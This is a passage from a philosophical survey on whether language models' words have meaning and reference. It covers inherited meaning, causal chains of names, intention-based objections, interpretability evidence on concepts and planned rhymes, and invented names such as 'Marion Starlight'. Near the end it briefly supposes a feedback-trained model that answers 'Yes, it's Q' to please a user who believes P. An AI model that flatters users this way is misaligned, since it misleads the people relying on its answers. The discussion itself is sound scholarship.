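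Unlike libraries, which contain only what people have put in them, language models constantly produce sentences that nobody has written before. If a model only passes on human meaning, it isn't clear where a new sentence could get any. Lederman and Mahowald offer bibliotechnists a solution, but they are not convinced that bibliotechnism is true, partly because a model can also make up new names for new things.

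### Basic and derivative meaning

Their solution concerns individual inscriptions of words. If a teacher writes "Shakespeare" on a blackboard five times, she has made five inscriptions of one word. An inscription has basic meaning if an agent produced it directly, where an agent is anything with beliefs, desires and intentions. When a biographer writes "Shakespeare was born in 1564" in her manuscript, the sentence has basic meaning. The same sentence in a printed copy of her book has derivative meaning, because the right kind of causal chain links it to the manuscript. Nobody has to supervise the chain, so even the faulty copier's accidental copies have derivative meaning.

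Basic and derivative meaning don't correspond to Searle's original and derived intentionality. For Searle, even the biographer's own sentence has derived intentionality, so basic and derivative meaning are both kinds of derived intentionality. The printed copy is one step further from a mind than the manuscript, and if bibliotechnists are right, a language model's text is further still.

### From a photocopier to "Plato was born in 1564"

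Lederman and Mahowald work up to language models through a series of simpler devices, all of which get their words from human text:

| Device | How it produces text | Do its words inherit meaning? | Do its sentences? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photocopier | Duplicates a page | Yes | Yes |
| Long-string model | Chooses each word to follow the previous thousand or so | Yes | Yes |
| Single-word model | Draws words at random from its training text | Yes | No |
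| Two- or three-word model | Chooses each word to follow the previous one or two | Yes | Probably not, though short phrases may |
| Name-swapping model | Replaces the names in a sentence with other names | Yes | Yes, even if they are new |

The long-string model chooses each word to fit the previous thousand. Any particular run of a thousand words probably occurs only once in the training text, so the model will keep copying the same passage.

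The single-word model copies words from its training text, picking them one at a time. Nearly everything it prints is gibberish, but suppose that by luck it prints "Shakespeare was born in 1564". "Shakespeare" still refers to the poet, because the model copied it from an author who was referring to him. According to Lederman and Mahowald, however, the sentence as a whole means nothing. The five words may have come from five different books, and how those authors combined their words doesn't explain why the model combined these. Lederman and Mahowald would say the same even if the model had happened to copy all five words, in order, from one line of one book.

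A two-word model does a little better. It may print "Shakespeare wrote plays" because "wrote" often follows "Shakespeare" and "plays" often follows "wrote". But when it chooses "plays", it takes only "wrote" into account. Lederman and Mahowald therefore think that such a model can pass on the meaning of a short phrase but probably not of a longer sentence. As we lengthen the string that a model takes into account, its sentences gradually become more coherent, and there may be no exact length at which they begin to mean something. This needn't worry a bibliotechnist, since there is also no exact point at which a smudged photocopy becomes illegible.

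The name-swapping model is the first device to produce a new sentence with inherited meaning. Given "Shakespeare was born in 1564", it may output "Plato was born in 1564". This sentence is false, but it is about Plato, and perhaps nobody had ever written or thought of it before. The name comes from a different source than the rest of the sentence. Lederman and Mahowald think the result is still meaningful because the model reliably preserves the grammatical structure of the input, so the new sentence inherits its structure as well as its words.

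### Sensitivity to intelligibility

A language model does much more than swap names, so we need a more general account of what makes its words fit together. Grammar is not enough, because a sentence can be grammatical and contain only ordinary words without meaning anything, as in "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail."

Lederman and Mahowald call a string of words intelligible in English if someone could understand an inscription of it in line with the conventions of English. A sentence about quantum chemistry can be intelligible even though most people wouldn't understand it. "Shakespeare was born in 2023" is intelligible too, so a chatbot that gets its facts wrong can still produce meaningful text. But an intelligible sentence need not be meaningful. The sentence in the sand is intelligible because people understand other inscriptions of the same words, but it has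 no causal connection to anyone who used those words to say something.

The proposal is that a model's new sentences inherit meaning if the model copies its words from human text and combines them in a way that is causally sensitive to the intelligibility of that text. As a rough test of causal sensitivity, they ask two questions:

1. If the training text had the property, would the model reliably produce text that has it?
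2. If the training text lacked the property, would the model reliably produce text that lacks it?

Language models seem to pass. They nearly always produce intelligible text, and they would produce gibberish if developers had trained them on gibberish. The single-word model fails on the first question because it produces nonsense even when trained on intelligible books.

Lederman and Mahowald say that passing this test is neither necessary nor sufficient for causal sensitivity. A device could also pass without its output getting its meaning from the training text. For example, it could print "It is raining" if its training text is intelligible and random letters if not. That sentence would get its meaning from whoever stored it in the device. The test is therefore useful only alongside the other half of the account, that the words come from the training text.

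The proposal also helps answer the objection that a language model can't produce anything meaningful because it only predicts the next token. A photocopier responds to patterns of light and dark, not to words, but it reliably produces words when we feed it words. Similarly, a model that learned only which letters tend to follow which might become good enough to produce real words every time, and Lederman and Mahowald would then say that those words inherited their meaning. On their view, whether the output inherits meaning depends on which features of human text affect it, and a model can be sensitive to meaningful features even if it was trained only to predict.

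### Peano and the ignorant student

People also talk about things they have never encountered and know almost nothing about. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2024) imagine a student, Luke, who first hears of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano from a one-sentence article. According to the article, Peano proved in 1931 that arithmetic is incomplete. In fact, Kurt Gödel proved this. Luke then texts a friend, "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete."

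Luke's message is false. If "Peano" in the message referred to whoever fits Luke's beliefs, the name would refer to Gödel and the message would be true. So the name must refer to Peano, even though Luke couldn't distinguish Peano from Gödel and his one substantial belief about Peano is mistaken. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in the sand, it would not be false, because it would not be about anybody.

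Kripke's explanation is that names pass from person to person. Someone gave Peano his name, others learned it from them, and a chain of uses eventually reached Luke through the article. His "Peano" refers to the man at the start of the chain. Putnam adds that we often defer to experts. Many people can't tell an elm from a beech, but their word "beech" still refers to beeches because they use it for whatever tree the experts do. Philosophers call this general approach externalism because it makes reference depend partly on facts outside the speaker's head.

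Suppose that developers train a language model on the article Luke read, and it outputs "Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic." A sceptic may object that the model received only strings of symbols, which don't determine what they refer to. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that those strings have a history, because people wrote them and used them to refer to things. The model has no access to that history, but neither does Luke, who wrongly thinks that the name traces back to the person who proved incompleteness.

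This is a good answer to the objection that symbols alone can't refer, but it doesn't show that the model is a link in the chain. Mandelkern and Linzen think that depends on whether the model belongs to our speech community. Chatbots' fairly ordinary use of language is some evidence that it does, though the two don't consider it decisive. If members must be able to draw the usual inferences, such as from "This is an elm" to "This is a tree", then models should qualify, since connections between words are what they learn best. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether members must also intend to follow the community's usage.

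They end with the case of Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber, with only a screen that displays text and responds to his brainwaves. He gradually learns to send messages such as "Get me out of here!" and "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete." Most people would probably say that he refers to Peano. If so, isolation from the world doesn't by itself prevent reference. But Izzy has a human brain and presumably wants to get out, so someone who thinks language models have no minds can agree that he refers to Peano without drawing any conclusion about models.

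### Training in place of an intention

Kripke said that someone who learns a name must intend to use it with the same reference as the person they learned it from. If you hear about Napoleon and name your pet aardvark "Napoleon", you have not continued the chain of use that leads back to the emperor. This condition seems to prevent language models from inheriting reference if they have no intentions. In *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, Koch assumes that they have none and argues that their words refer anyway.

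According to Koch, when people learn a name, something has to keep their later uses in line with earlier ones, and an intention to use it as others do will achieve this. After that, they mostly use the name without thinking about its reference, so he thinks it is enough that they don't decide to use it differently. He argues that training can do for a language model what the intention does for a person, because developers build models to use words "in just the same way" as the training text does. A model without intentions also can't decide to change what a name refers to. He accepts that engineers could build a system that departed from human usage, but current models are not like that.

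Koch extends the argument to words such as "water" and "gold". People can introduce these words by pointing to samples and then pass them on like names, even if nobody yet knows what the samples are made of. Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, where the liquid in the rivers looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition. When people there say "water", they refer to their liquid, not ours.

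If chains and training both work as Koch thinks, identical models can produce words that refer to different things. Suppose people on Twin Earth wrote texts that matched ours letter for letter and trained a model on them exactly as we trained ours. The two models would have the same weights and give the same answers, but "water" would refer to a different liquid in each model's text. We therefore can't discover what a model's words refer to by examining only the model, just as we couldn't discover what the two-bitser's state Q meant by taking the machine apart.

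Koch also considers Gareth Evans's theory that a name refers, roughly, to the main causal source of the information that a speaker associates with it. Evans was thinking of beliefs and knowledge, but Koch suggests that a model's statistical data about a name could play the same role. The data about "Napoleon" come from texts whose writers had information about Napoleon, and most of that information ultimately came from him. *Reference without intentions in large language models* (Pepp, 2025) starts from Kripke and Keith Donnellan's criticism of the older theory that a name refers to whatever fits a certain description.

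### Green's objection and Koch's reply

In *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, Green doubts that language models use words in just the way people do. A model represents words as vectors, and it would take a good deal of evidence to show that people do the same. A person can see a beach ball and call it red, whereas a text-only model can't see. The training text also contains apologies and warnings, and Koch doesn't claim that a model can apologise or warn.

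Green nevertheless agrees that a model's words have their usual meanings, and he thinks this can be shown more easily. He uses the philosopher J. L. Austin's notion of a phatic act. To perform one, a speaker must utter words in a way that is sensitive to their grammar, but need not know what they mean. "Mbwa anabweka" is Swahili for "The dog barks". Someone who knew only that the first word was a noun and the second a verb could still utter the sentence, and if the dog was barking, would have said something true without knowing what it was. Language models are highly sensitive to grammar, so Green concludes that they perform phatic acts and that their words carry their standard meanings. Unlike Koch's argument, this one also covers words such as "not" and "every", which nobody could have introduced by pointing to a sample.

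Koch responds in *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?* that he meant that a model continues earlier uses of a word, by whatever mechanism, not that people and models process words alike. A person who couldn't apologise could still refer to Napoleon. This seems right, since Luke couldn't recognise Peano, and the theory of chains is meant to explain how he can refer to Peano anyway.

Koch also argues that phatic acts require intentions after all. Austin wrote that the speaker must utter the words "as belonging to" a certain vocabulary, and Koch takes this to mean that the speaker must intend them to be words of that language. If a competent speaker coughs and the noise happens to sound exactly like "go", she has not said "go".

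This argument is awkward for someone who thinks training can replace an intention. If training can keep a model's "Napoleon" referring to Napoleon, it is hard to see why it can't also make the model's output count as English. Green could therefore use Koch's answer, but he would then have to rely on a claim about how models are designed, which he wanted to avoid.

Koch has a better objection involving a made-up name. Suppose he utters "Buguhajorishka" at random, and someone he has never heard of happens to have that name. Even if he used the name grammatically, he hasn't referred to that person. Sensitivity to grammar may explain why a string of words is a sentence, but it can't explain what connects a name to one person and not another. For that we need something like a chain. The two accounts therefore work best together, much as Lederman and Mahowald combine inherited words with a separate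 explanation of how those words form a sentence.

### When a name has several bearers

A chain may still leave it unclear which of several people a name refers to. The training text contains many uses of "Aristotle" for the ancient philosopher and some for the shipping magnate Aristotle Onassis. A model doesn't copy the name from any single passage, because training on all of them helped set its weights. When a person says "Aristotle", we can ask which one she meant, but this won't help with a model if it has no intentions.

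Green says that the rest of the text will often show which man the name "Aristotle" refers to. In a sentence about the doctrine of the four causes, it presumably refers to the philosopher, and in one about Jackie Onassis, to the magnate. In other cases there may be no fact about which man it refers to, but Green points out that people, too, are sometimes ambiguous without realising it.

Mandelkern and Linzen suggest that we could also look inside the model. In "Kim won't eat the kiwi", for example, the kiwi may be a fruit or a bird. The language model BERT gives the same word different vectors in different contexts, and these vectors tend to form a separate cluster for each sense. The vector for "kiwi" may therefore show which sense the word has even when the sentence doesn't. This would be useful evidence, but it changes the account slightly. Human speakers still give "kiwi" both of its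 possible meanings, but an internal state of the model helps determine which one it has on this occasion.

### The model as a consumer of names

Grindrod (2024) also thinks a language model's text is meaningful, but he doesn't think of the model as a kind of copier. He agrees that we have no good reason to think it has mental states about the world. In pre-training, a network only has to predict words, and it could do this just as well with an invented language whose words referred to nothing. He finds it implausible that the comparatively small amount of later training could produce such states. But he thinks something can use language meaningfully without them.

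Grindrod's argument draws on Evans's later work, which divides the people who share a practice of using a name into producers and consumers. Producers know the bearer of the name, can recognise him and can add new information about him, as Napoleon's officers could. Consumers have no such contact and rely on information already in circulation. Everyone alive today is only a consumer of the name "Napoleon", but we don't say that historians merely copy it or fail to talk about him. Grindrod thinks that a language model is a consumer too, because it has absorbed the information that goes with a name and can rephrase it, expand on it and answer questions about it.

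Evans also thought that speakers must intend to take part in the practice, but Grindrod leaves this requirement out. Evans wanted it mainly to explain which practice a speaker is taking part in when two people share a name. Grindrod thinks that other facts, such as what comes later in the conversation, might explain this instead. People may have needed intentions to establish a convention, but it doesn't follow that everyone needs the same intentions each time they use it. Grindrod believes that Millikan's theory of language also supports his conclusion.

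However, a consumer must do more than store the right information. A printed encyclopedia contains much of the information that goes with "Napoleon", but nobody would say that it uses the name. The difference must be that the model can use the information flexibly. A bibliotechnist could agree that this ability is impressive but insist that only something with beliefs and intentions can use language. Lederman and Mahowald don't argue for this claim, because they stipulate that only agents produce basic meaning. If Grindrod is right, something could use words meaningfully without being an agent in their sense.

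This would still not give the model's words original content, because a consumer of a name depends on producers, whose thoughts and perceptions connected the name to its bearer. But a historian who uses "Napoleon" also depends on producers, so the model and the historian would be in the same position with respect to that word.

### What the model inherits, and whether it refers

These accounts agree that human language gives a model's text its meaning, but they differ on how this happens and how much credit the model deserves:

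| | What the text inherits | How it does so | Does the model itself refer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lederman and Mahowald, for the bibliotechnist | The meaning of words and the intelligibility of whole sentences | The model copies words and combines them with sensitivity to intelligibility | No |
| Mandelkern and Linzen | The reference of words | A chain of uses runs through a speech community | Leave open |
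| Koch | The reference of names and words for kinds | Training continues the chain without an intention | Leaves open |
| Green | The standard meaning of words and sentences | The model produces words with sensitivity to grammar | Leaves open |
| Grindrod | A place in established practices of using words | The model absorbs and uses the information that goes with a name | Uses words meaningfully, without mental states |

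On causal-history accounts, the meaning of a model's text depends on what people did in the past, not on what anyone thinks of the text now. A photocopied page about Shakespeare would still refer to him if everyone who reads English died, and so would a chatbot's answer about him. Inherited meaning therefore differs from the content of a makeshift gauge, which has that content only as long as people use it. Inherited meaning is still derived, because people's intentional states conferred it, but those people don't have to be the model's users or even be alive.

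Whether the model itself refers to anything is a separate matter, because speakers and their words can refer to different things. In Green's example, his neighbour says "That deerhound is beautiful" about a wolfhound. Her word refers to deerhounds, but she is referring to the wolfhound because she wants him to look at it. If a model has no intentions, it can't refer to one thing while its words refer to another.

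Koch has some sympathy for the view that a language model always refers to whatever its words refer to, though he doesn't argue for it. Without a further condition, the same rule would imply that a photocopier refers to Shakespeare whenever it copies his name. Anyone who claims that the model itself refers, and not just its words, has to identify something it does that a photocopier doesn't. Grindrod's appeal to flexible use is one attempt to do this.

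## The view that a language model's text has no meaning, even an inherited one

Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree that a photocopy of a book has meaning, because the author meant something by the words and the copier preserved them. But they deny that a language model's text inherits meaning in a similar way. They argue from two premises:

1. Words have a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if someone produced them with the right intentions.
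2. Language models don't have intentions of that kind.

If both premises are true, a model's outputs are literally meaningless, however useful they may be.

### What an intention is supposed to settle

Suppose Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window." The word "bat" can mean a flying mammal or a piece of sports equipment, so she could be making either of two claims. Sita thinks she has seen the animal. Everyone else can see that the thing in the window is a baseball bat, and they take her to be talking about that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that Sita has said something false. Since her listeners' interpretation would make the sentence true, her intention seems to settle which claim she made.

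Pronouns raise the same problem. In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses", "she" and "her" could each refer to either woman. If only the speaker's intention can settle which woman each pronoun refers to, then when a model produces these sentences, there is no fact about who wore whose glasses.

The argument so far covers only ambiguous sentences. To extend it to other sentences, Hattiangadi and Schoubye point out that any string of letters could belong to many possible languages. "There is something in the boot" is about a car in British English and footwear in Canadian English, and they think an intention is needed to determine which conventions apply.

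The intention doesn't have to be conscious. Sita has one concept for the animal and another for the equipment. If a belief containing the animal concept leads her to speak, she implicitly intends to refer to the animal. Even a child who has never thought about conventions can have intentions like this.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye think models lack even these. If we ask Sita how to get from Jackson Heights, in Queens, to New York University, she remembers which train goes there and tells us. They say a model has no memories of the neighbourhood or the train. It splits the question into tokens and calculates which tokens are likely to follow, so if it has any implicit beliefs, they are about tokens.

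### Meaning supplied by readers

People nevertheless learn things from chatbots every day. Hattiangadi and Schoubye explain this with "ersatz" meaning, which readers give to a text by pretending that a competent speaker produced it. If an ant's trail happened to spell out the sentence about the bat, Sita might automatically read it as about an animal, but if pressed, she would agree that the trail means nothing.

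Suppose a user asks whether any mammals can fly, and a chatbot answers, "Yes, a bat is a mammal and it has the ability to fly." The user takes "bat" to mean the animal because the answer would otherwise be irrelevant and obviously false. She forms a true belief, although on this view the chatbot hasn't told her anything.

Pretence may explain how the user arrives at her interpretation, but not why such interpretations so often turn out to be true. She can learn zoology from a model's text but not from ant trails. The obvious explanation is that the model learned from people who used "bat" to say things about bats. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could accept this, since tree rings also carry information without having linguistic meaning.

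Suppose another reader thinks the chatbot's answer is about baseball bats and complains that it is absurd. According to Hattiangadi and Schoubye, he has chosen an unhelpful interpretation but hasn't, strictly speaking, misunderstood the answer, because there was nothing to understand. Most people would say he had misread it.

### Taking over a name

Hattiangadi and Schoubye also use Kripke's condition that someone who takes over a name must intend to keep its reference. They apply it against Mandelkern and Linzen's comparison of a model with a student who knows almost nothing about Peano. In their view, what matters is the student's intention to defer, however little she knows. She acquired a concept of Peano from what she read, and that concept explains her later uses of the name. If she decided to call her pet aardvark "Peano", she would need a second concept.

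Stone and Stojnić reject Kripke's condition even for people. They hold that when someone names an aardvark "Napoleon", the name is a new word spelled the same as the emperor's, much as English has two words spelled "bat". This is why "Napoleon lost the battle of Waterloo, and needs a bath" can't be about both the emperor and the aardvark. On their view, reference depends on which word a speaker produces, and they argue that her intentions don't settle that either.

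Stone and Stojnić use slips of the tongue as evidence. Suppose someone means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae but says "Rats belong to the family Felidae." In a quiz she would lose the point because what she said is false, even though she did not mean to say anything about rats. Stone and Stojnić explain that a thought activates several related words in the speaker's memory, and the most active one comes out even if it is wrong.

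This is awkward for Hattiangadi and Schoubye, who hold that Sita's "bat" refers to an animal because her concept of the animal led her to say it. The quiz contestant's concept of a cat led her to say "rats", but the word still means rats. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that she intended to speak English, and that the conventions of English determined what her word meant. That is reasonable, but they would be conceding that a particular word can mean something nobody intended on that occasion. The people who wrote a model's training text also intended to write English.

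### One vector or many

The claim that models lack implicit intentions rests partly on how they encode words. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that a model gives the word "bat" the same vector whether it means the animal or the equipment, so no state involving that vector could determine which one the output is about.

This is true only at the model's input, where it looks up one fixed vector for each token. In the models behind chatbots, each layer then adjusts that vector using information from the tokens before it. The vectors for "bat" can therefore differ by sense, as BERT's vectors for "kiwi" did. Stone and Stojnić describe how training produces such differences for "racket". The model predicts better if it gives the word one kind of vector near "tennis" and "serve" and another near "din" and "banging".

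The same point applies to names. Hattiangadi and Schoubye worry that if a model has a single vector for "Muhammad", the name may refer to the famous boxer even when the model's output gives some other Muhammad his credit score. But by the later layers, the vector would reflect the conversation about credit.

If a model opened a text with "A bat is stuck in the window", there might be nothing in the context or the model to favour either meaning of "bat". We could fairly say that this sentence had no determinate meaning, but that doesn't make the answer about flying mammals meaningless.

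Hattiangadi and Schoubye also say that information about the communicative function of text is lost when the model encodes it. Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, tested a similar claim with a linear probe, a simple classifier used to detect information in a model's internal states. In six models from four families, the probe detected whether a person sharing something wanted recognition or an evaluation, although three of the models tended not to act on this information. The work is a preprint by one independent researcher, and it concerns the user's intentions, not the model's. But the probe couldn't have found this information if encoding had destroyed it.

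### Concepts and planned words

Researchers have also looked for internal states that lead to a model's words the way Sita's concepts lead to hers. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic released in 2024. Features are patterns of internal activity that respond to a recognisable concept.

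When the researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which helped produce the answer "Austin". When they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features instead, the model answered "Sacramento". The model also had a more direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin, but this process is still much closer to Sita recalling and reporting a fact than Hattiangadi and Schoubye's description suggests.

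Many of the features aren't tied to one language. The model used largely the same ones to find the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. When the researchers replaced its features for opposites with features for synonyms taken from an English prompt, it gave a suitable synonym in each of the three languages.

The researchers also studied how the model writes rhyming couplets. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active before the second line began, and the "rabbit" features helped produce the word "like" earlier in that line. In 25 other poems, the researchers activated features for "rabbit" or "green" at the same point, and the model ended its line with the chosen word 70% of the time. One line written with the "rabbit" features active ended in "a timid hare", which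 suggests that these features represent more than a string of letters.

These are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half the poems they examined, and they say their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Studies of other models have had mixed results:

- Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, changed internal states at the end of a couplet's first line. Across 23 models, this could alter both the later rhyme and the words leading up to it.
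- Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, required evidence that a representation of a later word causes that word and also shapes the words before it. In the largest Qwen-3 model whose internal states they studied, features for "accountant" led the model to write "an" instead of "a". In couplets, however, even large models seldom planned far ahead.
- Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, could detect the coming rhyme at the line break in three families of models. But only one model, Gemma-3-27B, relied on that information there, while the others kept using the word they had to rhyme with.

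Maar and colleagues often made their change at the last word of the first line, so in some models they may have altered the word that the next line had to rhyme with, rather than a plan for that line. This makes the evidence for planning in couplets weaker than it looks from the number of models, though the "accountant" result is harder to explain without planning.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe implicit intentions as connections from internal representations to behaviour. The Texas features have the right kind of effect on behaviour, so they seem to qualify if they represent Texas. Researchers call them "Texas" features because they are active when the model processes text about Texas, and a sceptic can say that this shows only a connection with certain words. But "bat" already has two meanings in English, so an internal state can select one of them without establishing the word's connection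 to flying mammals. Models seem to have states that can make this selection, whether or not we call them intentions, and this is most of what the example of Sita requires.

### English*

Hattiangadi and Schoubye have another argument, which applies even if a model can distinguish the two uses of "bat". They imagine a community that speaks English*, a language with the same grammar as English but very different meanings, and suppose that its texts have the same statistical patterns as ours. A model trained on those texts would plausibly learn the same weights as one trained on English, and give the same answers. They conclude that models are sensitive only to patterns that accompany the intelligibility of human text, and not to the intelligibility itself, as Lederman and Mahowald had proposed they were.

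However, speakers of English* can understand their own texts, and they could understand the model's output too. The example changes what the text means without making it unintelligible, whereas Lederman and Mahowald's test is about what would happen if the training text were unintelligible. In *Consciousness, normativity, and intrinsic meaning in large language models*, Krzanowski (2025) comes closer to that case by imagining a model trained on grammatical nonsense. He expects it to produce fluent but meaningless text, and takes this as a reason to deny that models inherit meaning. But we should expect the same result if a model's text does get its meaning from the training text.

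The argument from English* also seems to prove too much. A photocopier would make exactly the same marks if its owners spoke English*, yet Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that photocopies have meaning. So a device can pass on meaning even if it would work the same way whatever the words meant. They can reply that a photocopier preserves what an author wrote, whereas a model writes new sentences. That difference may be a reason to doubt that whole sentences inherit meaning, but it is separate from the argument from English*.

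English* extends Koch's case of identical models on Earth and Twin Earth from the word "water" to a whole vocabulary, but Koch drew the opposite conclusion from his case. English* is a good argument against the claim that a model could work out from text alone what its words refer to, but not against inheritance, because its defenders already hold that the meaning comes from people outside the model.

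### Meaning as conceptual role

Another response is that meaning doesn't have to come from a connection with things in the world. *Meaning without reference in large language models* (Piantadosi and Hill, 2022) argues that a concept gets its meaning mainly from its relations to other concepts, or its conceptual role. A postage stamp could be made of glass, be too small to see or be tracked entirely online. What makes it a stamp is roughly that someone pays for it and attaches it to a letter to have the letter delivered. A model that has learned how stamps relate to payment, letters and delivery has therefore learned an important part of what "stamp" means, even if it has never seen one.

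Logical words suit this theory especially well, because a word like "and" doesn't refer to an object. If "it is raining and it is cold" is true, then each part is true, and if both parts are true, so is the whole. Someone who follows these rules when using "and" seems to mean what we mean by it.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply with the example of an AND-gate, an electronic component that outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1. The 1 can stand for "true", a high voltage or a bright lamp. The pattern of inputs and outputs is the same in each case, but it has to do with joining statements only if 1 stands for "true". They conclude that a model's "and" expresses conjunction only if the sentences it joins already express something true or false, and they deny that those sentences do.

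This reply succeeds against the claim that a pattern of use is enough for meaning. A model's vocabulary forms a far richer pattern than an AND-gate does, but English* would preserve that whole pattern. The reply shows that a model's "and" is meaningless only if we already accept that its sentences are meaningless. If "it is raining" inherits a meaning from the people who wrote the training text, the model's "and" has statements to join.

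Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as one part of a concept's role, important for only some words, so they don't claim that relations between concepts are all there is to meaning. They also count a sentence as intended, in one sense, if it arises from an internal representation of its meaning. On their view, models therefore have at least some of the intentions that Hattiangadi and Schoubye say models lack.

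## Whose intentions could give an AI system's text its meaning

A chatbot's "Napoleon" may be about Napoleon because people had already used the name for him, but this can't explain how a name the model has just made up could refer to anyone. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4, an OpenAI model, to pick a historical person and give facts about them under an invented name, without ever revealing who the person was, while they tried to guess. GPT-4 wrote about "Marion Starlight", who was born in the 18th century, wrote a famous pamphlet against the French monarchy and played a critical role in the Revolution. Starlight became increasingly paranoid, worked with the Committee of Public Safety during the Terror, and died in the Thermidorian Reaction.

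The name "Marion Starlight" plausibly refers to Maximilien Robespierre. But nobody had called him that in the training text, so the name can't have inherited its reference from an earlier use. Lederman and Mahowald call this the novel reference problem.

In Lederman and Mahowald's second example, a model draws a new picture out of typed characters, names parts of it and then describes it using those names. Suppose it draws two towers and calls the taller one Bram. No author could have referred to that tower, because it didn't exist until the model drew it. Lederman and Mahowald don't show a model doing this, but they infer from other studies that models could.

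On Kripke's standard theory, someone who introduces a name must intend it to refer to a particular thing. If the model has no intentions, perhaps the required intention comes from one of the people around it.

### What the training text can still contribute

None of the people who wrote the training text wrote about Marion Starlight, but their intentions might still give the name its meaning, because they did write about the Terror and the Committee of Public Safety. A bibliotechnist could say that these inherited words make up a description, and that the new name refers to whoever fits it. "Jack the Ripper" works like this, since it refers to whoever committed certain murders. Similarly, "Bram" could refer to whatever fits the description "the taller tower in the picture above", which combines old words in a new way.

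This reply works best when the text defines the new name. If a contract defines "the Tenant" as Ada Brown, its later clauses about the Tenant are about her, even in a photocopy. Similarly, a model might write "I'll call the taller tower Bram", or a reasoning system might write "Robespierre" in its intermediate steps before it chooses an alias. In both cases, the new name could get its reference from words that already had one.

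GPT-4's text about Marion Starlight contained no such definition. Most of its description is also true of Louis Antoine de Saint-Just, who served on the same committee and was guillotined on the same day. If a player guessed Saint-Just, we would want to say she was wrong, but the description may not be enough to show it.

### The designers

A very precise thermometer may display a temperature that nobody has ever thought about. The reading still represents that temperature, apparently because the maker had a general intention that every number on the display would stand for the corresponding temperature.

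Older programs that generate text work much the same way. Stone and Stojnić mention banks' form letters, signs at railway stations and systems that turn weather simulations into written forecasts. When a form letter says "you", it refers to the customer who receives it, even though the designers never met her. A billboard that tells passing motorists "Jesus loves you" also addresses strangers, so this isn't unique to computers.

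In *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, the philosopher Samuel Wheeler (2025) argues that designers' intentions can also give a chatbot's text its meaning. He starts with messages from his bank. Wheeler shares an email account with his son, also called Samuel, and both get messages from the bank addressed to "SAMUEL". Each message is about only one of them, though nobody at the bank has either man in mind. When Wheeler filled in a form, he meant himself by "Samuel", and the bank's computer handled everything after that. Wheeler thinks the bank and its customers share a standing intention that such names refer to particular people, and that nobody has to be thinking about it when a message goes out.

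Wheeler denies that there is even a remote intention of this kind behind the names in ChatGPT's text. He also rejects Koch's view that training continues the chain of uses that leads back to a name's bearer. According to Wheeler, training uses people's posts only as data about which words tend to follow which. Similarly, someone could count how often "and" occurs in philosophy books without considering what Kant meant.

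But ChatGPT's designers intended it to give true and relevant answers, and they largely succeeded. A printer has no intentions either, but its low-ink message can be true because its makers designed it to report when ink is low. Wheeler thinks ChatGPT's answers are true or false for the same reason.

The comparison with counting makes training seem less sensitive to meaning than it is. The word that follows "Napoleon was exiled to" depends on what writers were trying to say, and ultimately on where Napoleon went. Wheeler also supports his account of training with ChatGPT's descriptions of how it works, which are weak evidence because at best they repeat what people have published about such models.

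Stone and Stojnić argue that designers' intentions can't explain a chatbot's text in the way they explain a form letter. The engineers of a traditional system decide what information it will express and in which words. A chatbot usually has no such information to put into words. When ChatGPT referred to Guinzburg's essays as "those pieces", no designer had decided that it would need to refer to them or that this phrase would be suitable.

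This is a problem for Wheeler's argument too. The thermometer's scale determines which temperature a reading represents, and the bank's records determine which Samuel a message concerns. Nothing that the designers of GPT-4 decided in advance determines whether Marion Starlight is Robespierre or Saint-Just. They may have intended the model's sentences to be true, but that doesn't tell us whom the sentences are about. (Wheeler thinks that ChatGPT treats names rather like detailed descriptions, so he would also have to deal with Saint-Just.)

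The designers may have intended any name the model introduced to refer to the person the model introduced it for. But this general intention works only if the model has already connected the name with someone, and that connection is what we wanted to explain.

Lederman and Mahowald have a different objection to the view that designers' intentions give a model's text its meaning. Suppose Team A builds a language model to measure how probable sentences are, for use in another program, and Team B builds an identical model as a chatbot. On this view, if someone asked both models to invent a name, only Team B's would produce meaningful text, which Lederman and Mahowald find odd.

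This objection is less decisive than it looks. Dennett's two-bitser came to mean something new when a Panamanian franchise put it to a new use, although nothing inside it had changed. Someone who accepts that could say that Team A's model produces meaningless text until someone uses it as a chatbot. But then the text would get its meaning from the purposes of the model's users rather than from Team A's intentions.

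### The people who rate and prompt the model

Lederman and Mahowald say that Coelho Mollo and Millière regard human feedback as critical to whether a model's text has meaning. A rater who prefers "Madrid is the capital of Spain" to "Seville is the capital of Spain" does so because she understands both sentences, so her understanding affects what the model later produces.

But models whose output nobody has rated also produce intelligible text. Lederman and Mahowald conjecture that these models could invent names well enough for their text to have an equal claim to meaning. Stone and Stojnić add that the scores need not correspond to a text's content. Suppose a user asks whether P or Q is right and says she thinks it's P. A model that has learned that people like to hear "yes" might answer "Yes, it's Q." The scores also reflect what groups of raters generally preferred, not what this user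 believes or needs to know.

The person who wrote the prompt is a better candidate for giving the name "Marion Starlight" its meaning, since she asked for the name. She may intend it to refer to whoever the surrounding text describes best. In a guessing game, though, she more naturally intends it to refer to whoever the model picked, which again requires the model to have picked someone.

Lederman and Mahowald also describe a case with no prompter. A program feeds random strings of words to a model, and one string happens to match their request for an invented name. The model answers as before. They judge that "Marion Starlight" would still refer to Robespierre, although nobody meant anything by the prompt.

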